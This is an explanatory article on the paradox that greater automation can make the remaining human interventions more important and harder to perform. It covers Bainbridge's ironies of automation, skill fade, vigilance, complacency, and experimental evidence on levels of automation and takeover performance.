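# The compensatory human intervention paradox: why more automation can increase the need for human oversight

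## What is the paradox, and who first described it?

The compensatory human intervention paradox is the idea that the more of a task a machine takes over, the more may depend on the human corrections that remain. In an automated chemical plant, for example, controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows at their set values and almost never fail. The operator mostly watches, and has far less to do than a predecessor who adjusted the process by hand. But when a controller does fail, the operator has to notice, work out what has gone wrong in a process that nobody has been steering, and bring it back under control, perhaps within minutes.

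Automation here means a machine carrying out a function that a person did or could do. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to acting. Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. A system can be highly automated but hardly autonomous, and Blackhurst, Gresham and Stone (2011), in *The autonomy paradox*, give the example of an air-launched cruise missile that flies a pre-programmed path to its target. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, also distinguish the two by technology, associating automation with fixed rules and predictable results, and autonomy with AI-driven systems.

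Human oversight means people monitoring a system, judging its behaviour and being able to correct or stop it. An intervention is a single act by which a person corrects, overrides, assists or stops the system. A person is in the loop if they must approve an action before it happens, and on the loop if they watch and can stop it, as the plant operator does. Usage varies, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) puts a person in the loop if they influence most or all of the system's decisions. Effective oversight takes more than having someone on the loop. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions: the overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The plant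 operator has enough power but may lack access to the facts.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist then at University College London. Bainbridge started from a view that designers may hold, that operators are unreliable and inefficient and should be removed from the system. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) recounts that managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, which investigators attributed partly to operator error.

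Bainbridge found two ironies in this attitude. The first is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems, so removing the operators does not remove human error. (She admitted that figures were scarce, because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers so hard to interpret.) The second, which is more central to her argument, is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. Nobody chose those tasks to suit a person or to fit together, so the operator may end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support in doing them.

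The plant operator now mostly monitors the automatic controllers and occasionally takes over. The owners installed the controllers because they do the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check that the controllers are doing it properly. A computer can process more variables than a person, and faster, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear why that judgement should be trusted if human judgement was not good enough for the original task. Bainbridge called this monitoring an impossible task. Taking over is no easier, because skill, memory and attention all suffer in someone who only watches. The paradox, as she put it, is that automating the process gives the operator a task that is possible only for someone who is already in active control.

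This leads to her "final irony", that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators who handle alarms throughout the day get practice on the job, but those at a plant that runs for years without trouble need separate training, and the plant's good record makes that expense look unnecessary.

Bainbridge expected substantial human involvement to continue, partly because automating some modes of operation costs more than the product justifies, and partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Strauch finds in her argument the deeper premise that every system can fail. A person is still not the right remedy for every failure, and Bainbridge wanted reliable automatic protection against faults that develop within seconds. She states her key claim cautiously, writing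 that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial "may be" the contribution of the operator. She supports it with reasoning and with examples from process plants and flight decks, but does not measure how the operator's importance changes as automation increases.

She was not the first to notice the problem. She quotes Bibby and colleagues, who wrote in 1975 that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people for supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement. They drew the "paradoxical conclusion" that automated systems are still systems of people and machines. This thesis is weaker than hers, because it says only that people remain necessary, not that their contribution grows. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, found much of her argument in a 1951 report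 on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Fitts and his co-authors urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they break down. They also expected pilots who rely too much on the autopilot to lose some skill in manual control.

Bainbridge combined these worries into one argument about design, and later researchers took up her version. According to Strauch, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing her paper by November 2016, compared with 564 for a 1980 paper by Wiener and Curry that had raised similar concerns about flight decks.

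### Three ways of dividing the work

An operator's job can end up as a collection of leftovers because of how designers divide work between people and machines. Engineers call this division function allocation, and *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hirose, 2020) examines three principles for it. Under the left-over principle, designers automate everything they can and leave people whatever is too complex to automate. Under the compensatory principle, they give each function to whichever is better at it, the person or the machine, so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Under the complementarity, or congruence, principle, they start from the joint work of people and machines and consider how the two will collaborate.

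The best-known tool of the compensatory principle is the Fitts list, eleven statements from the 1951 report about what people did better than the machines of the day and what those machines did better than people.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
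| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Keeping large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Maximising the number of actions that a machine performs amounts to the left-over principle. Suppose a company tells its designers to raise the share of actions that need no person. The designers then only have to ask whether a machine can perform each function, and people are left with the functions it can't. The target doesn't measure whether those tasks fit together, whether a person can do them when they come up, or whether that person ever gets any practice, so the share can rise every year while the job gets worse. Some formal methods begin in a similar way.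 *Function allocation myths, process and emerging methods* describes a process whose first questions are whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. The tasks are divided only if either answer is no.

The compensatory principle instead assigns each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine, so it can leave a function with a person even where a machine could manage it. Hirose objects that the assigned roles tend to stay fixed when the situation changes unexpectedly. De Winter and Dodou trace an older objection through several critics. Jordan argued in 1963 that a machine can replace any person who is comparable to it. Reason added in 1987 that a machine should perform any task that someone can describe exactly, which leaves people the tasks that nobody can define. In this way, the compensatory principle gradually reverts to the left-over principle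 as machines improve.

de Winter and Dodou reply that the list explicitly reserved for people abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, inductive reasoning among them. That defence has worn thin. They noted themselves that machine learning had already brought induction to computers. On a test of doctoral-level science questions where human experts score about 65%, the leading AI model of 2026 scores roughly 94%, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026). A designer who filled in the table today would have much less to write in the left-hand column.

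Advocates of complementarity reject the table. Dekker and Woods, whose papers de Winter and Dodou discuss, deny that people and computers have fixed strengths. They argue that exploiting a computer's strength creates new and often unexpected strengths and weaknesses in the people around it, and that designers should ask how to make the machine work well with people. In the chemical plant, this would mean deciding in advance what the operator must do and know during normal running to be useful when a fault occurs. De Winter and Dodou object that such theories are hard to test and do not tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. This weakness helps explain why practitioners surveyed in the 1990s still used the Fitts list, or variants of it, more than any other method.

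### Three claims that can come apart

Writers on the paradox often move between three claims without marking the change.

The importance claim is that more automation makes each remaining human intervention matter more. Someone who runs a plant by hand makes many small adjustments in a shift and can usually correct a poor one with the next. After automation, the only intervention left may be the one that stops a runaway reaction. Part of this increase is an averaging effect, because removing trivial interventions raises the average stakes of those that remain, even if no emergency is worse than before. The claim that automation also makes emergencies worse is stronger and needs separate evidence.

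The difficulty claim is that more automation makes each remaining intervention harder to perform well. One reason is lost practice. The World Economic Forum article uses the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and raises the question of when that lawyer loses the feel for a strategic omission. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that higher autonomy can shorten the time available to intervene and widen the range of things one person supervises.

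The workload claim is that more automation increases the total amount of human work. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. The evidence is thin because it comes from a talk at a 1980 symposium, but it shows how automation can add work.

None of these claims implies the others. The plant operator probably makes more important and more difficult interventions than a manual predecessor did, but still does less work in total. Pressing a well-marked emergency stop button is a very important intervention and a very easy one. Someone who checks hundreds of small refunds a day has a lot of work, though each refund matters little.

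The workload claim also depends on whether one counts the people doing a single task or the whole organisation. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, compares the five-inch guns on US destroyers. In the Second World War such a gun took between fifteen and twenty-seven sailors to operate, and on today's Arleigh Burke class it takes six. Yet the wartime Fletcher class had a crew of 329, and the modern ship has between three and four hundred, because the navy put the saved manpower to other uses on board. The case shows that an organisation can save labour on one task without shrinking, but it does not show that automating the gun created work.

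### Other names for the problem

"Compensatory human intervention paradox" appears to be a description rather than a standard term, as a web search found no page that uses the phrase. The design habit behind the problem follows the left-over principle, so the phrase has no special connection with the compensatory principle.

The closest established name is the automation conundrum, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley described in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system becomes more autonomous, reliable and robust, its operators' situation awareness falls, and they become less likely to be able to take over manually when needed. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The conundrum is a form of the difficulty claim and makes no claim about total work. Endsley identifies the cause more exactly than Bainbridge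 did, attributing part of the problem to reliability itself.

By contrast, the military "autonomy paradox" that Blackhurst and his co-authors described in the Armed Forces Journal is a claim about workload: systems meant to reduce the need for human operators require more manpower to support them. Liu and Xu write of a "paradox of autonomy and supervisability", the tension between how independently a system acts and how well people can supervise it, and credit it to Lawless and Sofge's *Evaluations* (2017). The chapter's abstract does not contain the phrase and is mostly about whether AI can model the interdependence of people and machines, so it is safer to credit the wording to Liu and Xu.

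Newer labels keep appearing as AI spreads. The World Economic Forum uses "oversight paradox" for the difficulty claim, with lost practice as the cause. In software security, *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) uses "paradox of autonomy" to mean that an organisation needs more assurance about delegated work as it delegates more interpretation and action to software. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds a paradox in the law. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight in proportion to factors that include a system's autonomy, and a more autonomous system is also more likely to count as high-risk. Part of the demand for human oversight therefore comes from rules, regardless of how often the system fails.

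The names are not interchangeable, and "autonomy paradox" has a nearly opposite use. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study of AI in healthcare, uses the term to mean that systems vendors describe as increasingly autonomous operate with less and less autonomy once hospitals deploy them.

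## Why are people poorly prepared to take over from a system that rarely fails?

An operator who takes over a failing plant must notice the failure, know what the plant is currently doing and have the skill to control it. Long stretches of trouble-free running give the operator little to notice, follow or practise. People also tend to check a reliable machine less, and may be unable to judge its decisions even when they do.

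### Skills fade without use

Bainbridge observed that experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with as few adjustments as possible, while a beginner's output swings back and forth around the target. Operators lose their feel for the size and timing of corrections without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching automatic controllers may have become a beginner again. Such an operator can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

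Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. Bainbridge also worried that, while the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, later generations would never have done so. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes a similar distinction for doctors between deskilling, in which they lose an ability they had, and never-skilling, in which they don't develop the ability because AI does the work through which they would have learned it.

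In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested hand-flying and thinking skills separately. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control inputs to make) turned off. Yet during the arrival, the pilots did not stray from their assigned course, speed or altitude significantly more often than with the autopilot on.

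The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. Nearly all could still operate the radio navigation equipment, but seven misplaced the point at which a pilot must abandon an approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and only one flew the whole sequence without an error. Most of the serious mistakes happened because pilots didn't check the chart to work out where the aircraft was and what came next.

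The researchers also switched off the warning system without telling the pilots and introduced instrument faults. All 16 noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but 12 still followed it more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 flew on until the stall warning sounded, and half of the pilots set it off between four and thirteen times.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they could not measure how much ability the pilots had lost. But their results fit a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots' memory for procedures and ability to keep track of a flight declined significantly, while their hand-eye skills lasted surprisingly well. Hand-flying still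 depends somewhat on practice. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 Airbus pilots fly an approach and landing by hand, and found that their level of practice and training made a significant difference.

### The colonoscopy dispute

In medicine, the debate focuses on *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps, which they used on some days but not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients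 before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This was a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes. The number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so haste remains a possible explanation. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, below their unaided rate in the first, which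 hints that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

Two later studies found no clear decline in doctors' unaided detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the period and 27.2% after it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the estimates do not rule out a moderate loss among the experienced doctors. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients over three years at a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its examination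 rooms. They found no decline in unaided detection, but doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which could mask a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations during the same weeks, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the tool made doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. This is more plausible than doctors forgetting their skills, since they had 27.6 years of experience on average and the study lasted months. The Japanese result is a problem for this explanation too, because doctors there also seem to have worked both with and without AI during the same period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

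*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) shows how quickly effort can drop after people use an AI assistant. In its experiment, 168 people worked on reading comprehension problems, about half of them with an assistant that the researchers later removed. On the last three problems, which everyone did unaided, the group that had used the assistant solved 76% and the control group 89%. The first group also skipped more problems, so part of the gap may reflect less willingness to try.

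### No current picture of the process

According to Bainbridge, someone who controls a process by hand remembers the latest readings along with predictions and decisions worked out for later in the shift. This picture takes time to build, and manual operators may come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automatic control has no such preparation and must act on minimal information. Human factors researchers call the resulting poor performance the out-of-the-loop problem.

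The readings may not help much either. Suppose a valve begins to leak and the controller compensates by opening another one. The temperature and pressure stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate, and the operator then has to take over with a fault that has been growing for hours. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" failures like this, and wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual movements, such as the second valve opening.

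*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a study in which Jones and Endsley classified situation awareness errors in reports of 143 aviation incidents. The most common error was a failure to monitor, most often because another task had distracted the person. Such reports leave out flights on which distraction did no harm, so they can't show how much automation raises the risk.

Casner and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by asking the pilots in their simulator, about every two minutes, what they were thinking about. The flight computer is supposed to free pilots to follow the progress of the flight, but they reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time when it was navigating, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30% of the variation). The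 correlation does not show whether wandering attention eroded their skill or whether weaker navigators were also less attentive.

### Rare events escape notice

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for submarines missed more and more signals as their watch went on. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a simulated radar display, the Clock Test. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Later researchers confirmed the decline in many other tasks and found that at least half of it usually happens in the first fifteen minutes.

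Bainbridge concluded from this work that it is "impossible" for people to monitor for unlikely abnormalities, and that automatic alarms must do it. This left open who would notice if the alarm system failed. Managers sometimes require operators to keep a log so that they look at the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. "Impossible" is also stronger than Mackworth's figures support, since they show that people got worse at watching but were still of some use. In some experiments with many sources of signals, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though people missed a good number of signals throughout.

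A miss can have two different causes, which signal detection theory separates. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person can tell a signal from the background. The criterion (c) is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. If H is the share of real signals that a person reports and F the share of non-signals reported by mistake, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Take someone who reports 90% of signals and 10% of non-signals. If this person becomes more cautious and the criterion rises by 0.75, misses go from 10% to about 30% while false alarms fall from 10% to about 2%. The person's ability to see the signal has not changed at all.

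*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which people were four times as likely to miss a target when targets appeared on 1% of trials instead of 50%. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professional searchers were no less prone to this shift than novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

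In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present on either 10% or 50% of trials, and often asked whether their minds had been on the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The two explanations may apply to different conditions. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts more when people learn after every trial whether they were right, and Dewis and colleagues gave no such feedback. An operator whose alarms are nearly always false gets a kind of feedback from each one, and may learn to expect that nothing is wrong.

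These experiments are a limited guide to control rooms. A picture of a suitcase stays on the screen until the searcher decides, but a warning sign in a running process may pass. Few of the studies used targets rarer than 1%, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that only three or four in every thousand women screened for breast cancer have it. Failures of a good automatic controller may be rarer still.

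### Complacency and automation bias

People may also monitor a machine too little because it has always worked. Bainbridge expected this complacency in any operator whose automatic controls had run acceptably for a long time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested the idea in 1993 by having people do simulated flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. People whose automation had a constant level of reliability caught fewer of its failures than those whose automation alternated between more and less reliable periods, which suggests that steady performance discourages checking.

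Similarly, Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected significantly less when they expected AI support. Some people are also more prone to complacency than others. Gawron describes a study of 40 students in which those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at monitoring an automated system. They also did worse at a manual tracking task, so the questionnaire may partly measure general inattention.

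However, people do not trust every machine. In experiments by Riley that Gawron reviews, students could let an automatic aid sort characters into letters and numbers. Only 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% under a high workload, but use did not fall after the aid failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third kept using the aid throughout its failure.

Automation bias means following the machine even though other available evidence contradicts it, whereas complacency means not looking for that evidence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* gives the example of clinicians who abandon a correct first judgement after receiving wrong advice from an AI system. The two errors can occur together, since someone who rarely checks is less likely to notice the contradiction. People can also misplace their trust in sources other than automation. In Casner and colleagues'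 altimeter test, the pilots who drifted off altitude disregarded the flight director's correct commands and followed a broken instrument.

### A task that may be impossible

The task might be impossible even for an operator who has all the right skills, knows the state of the plant and never stops paying attention. Bainbridge argues that a person cannot verify the decisions of a faster and more exact computer in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

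Human review can be a weak check on a machine that is rarely wrong. In an invented example, a machine makes yes-or-no decisions and is wrong once in 1,000 times, while the person reviewing them is wrong once in 20, independently of the machine. The two will disagree in about 5.1% of cases, and the person will be wrong in all but about one in 54 of those. The reviewer would make the decisions far worse by overriding the machine at every disagreement, and would not improve them by always deferring to it.

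Bainbridge's argument is weaker where the reviewer has evidence that the machine lacks, or can check the result without repeating the decision. An operator may not follow a controller's calculations but can still see that a tank is overflowing. A second altimeter lets a pilot discover that the first is wrong without knowing how either works. The argument applies best to decisions that nobody can judge until later, such as how to run a reaction whose product takes hours to test. She wrote that if people must check such decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even where that is less efficient.

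### What training can repair

Training helps most with fading skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them simulator practice. A simple simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites evidence that AI assistants can prevent a loss of unaided performance by guiding users instead of giving direct answers. Researchers had not yet shown that people taught this way do better than people who never used AI.

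Practising familiar faults prepares people poorly for new ones. The pilots who said their airline training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings handled the simulator faults no better than the others, perhaps because airlines practise only a few familiar failures. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge had recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems with whatever information is available. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

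Inattention to rare events is harder to correct. According to the National Academies, people who first practise with frequent signals do better later, even when signals become rare. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies, and only one, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved the detection of rare targets. It also produced more false alarms. A plant can't copy this method by making its automatic controllers fail more often, because operators would stop trusting them, as Bainbridge pointed out.

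Training cannot teach operators what state the plant will be in when it fails. They need time or a good display to work that out. Thoroughly practised emergency responses can give them some of that time if the designers foresaw the type of failure. Training also cannot make a person competent to judge decisions that are beyond human judgement.

### Is it a mistake to trust a reliable system?

Checking takes effort, so it can be reasonable to check a better system less. Suppose a system makes a harmful error with probability p, a check catches that error with probability q, and the error would do harm L. If a check takes effort k, measured in the same units as L, it is worth making only if p × q × L is greater than k. If the system becomes a hundred times more reliable, L has to be a hundred times larger to justify the same check. Since people also miss more errors when errors are rare, q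 is likely to fall as well.

Some apparent failures of attention may be sensible adjustments of this kind. The National Academies suggest that people become more reluctant to report signals during a watch perhaps because they learn how rare the signals are. Reliance can also improve overall results. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, where detection rose by 4 percentage points at the sites that adopted AI. A missed failure in an experiment is therefore weak evidence of complacency unless researchers also show that the person checked less than the risk warranted.

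Operators seldom know p for the situation they face. A system's good record reflects the conditions in which it has operated, and failures may cluster in unusual ones. In a chemical plant, L can be large enough to justify checks that almost never find anything. Even when checking less is the right choice, the operator loses practice and is less aware of the current state of the process, so a company that accepts such trust as reasonable cannot also treat the operator as a dependable last safeguard.

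## Does more automation make its failures harder to handle?

Lost practice and inattention help explain why someone who has been watching a machine may take over badly. The difficulty claim is that takeovers also get worse as the machine does more. To test this, researchers have to vary the degree of automation for the same task, let the automation work for a while, and then make it fail. Early experiments only compared automation with manual control, and few researchers compared several degrees of automation before the 1990s.

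### Stages and levels

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a widely used way of ranking automation. They divided a task into four stages, any of which a machine can take over. Suppose a patient's blood pressure starts to fall after an operation. In the first stage, gathering information, a monitor picks out the abnormal readings and alerts the doctor. In the second, analysing the information, software combines the readings with blood tests and identifies internal bleeding as the probable cause. In the third, choosing an action, it recommends giving fluids at a certain rate. In the fourth, carrying out the action, a pump delivers the fluids.

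Each stage can also be automated to different levels. At a low level in the third stage, the software lists several treatments and the doctor picks one. At higher levels, it recommends a single treatment, starts that treatment unless the doctor vetoes it, or starts it without asking. The stages are partly independent, so a hospital could fully automate diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment entirely to the doctor.

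Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree of automation if it covers a later stage or works at a higher level. This ranks systems without measuring the distance between them, so one system can't be called twice as automated as another. Some pairs can't be ranked at all. For example, one program might make the whole diagnosis and leave the treatment to the doctor, while another leaves the diagnosis to the doctor and then lists possible treatments.

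### Taking over at five levels of control

Endsley and Kiris published one of the first experiments of this kind in 1995. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies stored rules to reach a decision. People either decided alone, decided with the system's advice, approved its choice before it acted, could veto its choice, or had no say. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

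People who had worked with more automation generally took longer to decide after it failed, and had known less about the situation before the failure. Endsley and Kiris concluded that intermediate levels of automation preserved people's awareness of the situation and their ability to decide after a failure better than full automation did. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

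They thought the most likely cause was the shift from working out a decision to receiving one. People remember information better when they produce it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. A doctor has to think about the patient's blood pressure to choose a rate of fluids, but may not think about it when watching a pump start automatically. This effect occurs within a single session, so it does not depend on skills fading over years.

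### The lumberjack effect

Later experiments gave conflicting results. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) describes a "lumberjack effect", in which a higher degree of automation helps more while it works but does more harm when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Wickens published in 2014 with Linda Onnasch, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey.

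The four researchers searched for studies from 1990 onwards that compared at least two degrees of automation, and found 18. Few of these reported effect sizes, so the researchers instead ranked the conditions in each experiment from manual control upwards, and then ranked the results. Conditions tied on a result unless they differed significantly. "Failure" meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand.

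Kendall's tau (τ) measures how far two rankings agree. It takes every pair of conditions and asks whether the one with more automation also had the higher result:

τ = (A − D) / √[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)]

Here A is the number of pairs that agree, D the number that disagree, N the number of all pairs, and T₁ and T₂ the number of pairs tied on the first and second ranking. Suppose doctors treat patients unaided, with software that recommends fluids, or with software that gives them. These three conditions form three pairs. τ is 1 if results improve with each step up in automation and −1 if they worsen with each step. If the recommending software does best and the unaided doctors do worst, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is 0.33. The overall figures are averages in which every experiment counts equally.

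| As automation increased | Experiments | Rose | Little or no relation | Fell | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while it worked | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.509 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.294 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.242 |

More automation clearly helps while it works, but the harm after a failure is less certain, since four of the nine experiments did not find it. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction, and got p-values of 0.03 for performance after a failure and about 0.05 for situation awareness. Two-tailed tests would roughly double these, putting both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Wickens himself calls the effect on situation awareness weak and notes that its correlation with poor takeovers does not prove causation.

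Tau also doesn't measure how much worse people did. An experiment with only two conditions can score only −1, 0 or 1, however large the difference between them. The averages may also understate the trend, because small experiments often miss real differences, which the ranking method then records as ties.

### From analysing to choosing

The researchers then looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. Participants' expertise, the number of tasks they did at once and the type of display made no clear difference. The trade-off seemed to depend on whether automation moved from the second stage, analysing information, to the third, choosing an action. In the hospital example, the automation would go from telling the doctor that the patient is probably bleeding to telling the doctor to give fluids. Across six experiments that included this change, the average tau for performance was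 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed.

The second figure is striking, but only two of the six experiments had measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey co-authored both. The researchers also noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, so it needed a separate test.

Wickens describes an experiment that he ran with Li and others at the University of Michigan, using a simplified version of a NASA simulator for a robotic arm. People had to steer the arm around hazards to a target, which was hard because they had to combine three camera views. Some steered by hand, some followed an orange line that showed the correct path, and some watched while an autopilot followed the line. After several hours of practice, they completed six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh, the researchers supplied wrong coordinates, so the line led into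 a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed.

The autopilot gave the best speed and accuracy while it worked, but on the seventh trial, people using it hit the table with the arm or entered forbidden areas most often. The orange line also improved routine performance, and it did little harm when it was wrong. This fits the idea that people cope better if they still act for themselves. The test isn't wholly independent of the meta-analysis, which had already included this experiment's results for routine performance, workload and situation awareness, but not its results for failure.

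Wickens also reports work with Fitri Trapsilawati on whether better situation awareness reduces the drop in performance when automation fails. They gave 48 people with experience of air traffic control an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft too close to another. People resolved fewer conflicts on this first failure, but the drop was much smaller among those who had an extra display showing the aircraft's heights. People with the display also answered more questions about the traffic correctly. This supports loss of awareness as a cause of poor takeovers. It doesn't show that a higher degree of automation is worse, because the study didn't test failures of a lower-degree aid.

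### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in these experiments were students who had just learned the task. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used anyone else, and that one of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. They find little evidence of a trade-off in those four studies and doubt that results from simple laboratory tasks apply to complex workplaces.

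Their doubt is fair, but the four studies provide little evidence against the effect. Only one, which tested air traffic controllers, counted towards the average for performance after a breakdown, and it found no relation. Another, by Sarter and Schroeder, tested airline pilots and counted only towards the average for routine performance, though the meta-analysis mentions it as an example of the trade-off.

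Jamieson and Skraaning also had their own data from nuclear plant simulators. Their 2019 article, which started the main dispute, describes an experiment with licensed operators and a computerised procedure system, which guides a crew through a test of the plant's pressure relief system. The crews worked manually or with one of three degrees of automation, and a valve failed to close during the test.

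*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) had already presented what appears to be the same experiment, run in 2002. The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness was higher with more automation, contrary to the prediction. Only the operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems supported the lumberjack effect, as they reported a statistically reliable increase in difficulty. In the 2019 article, Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to the performance measures and concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

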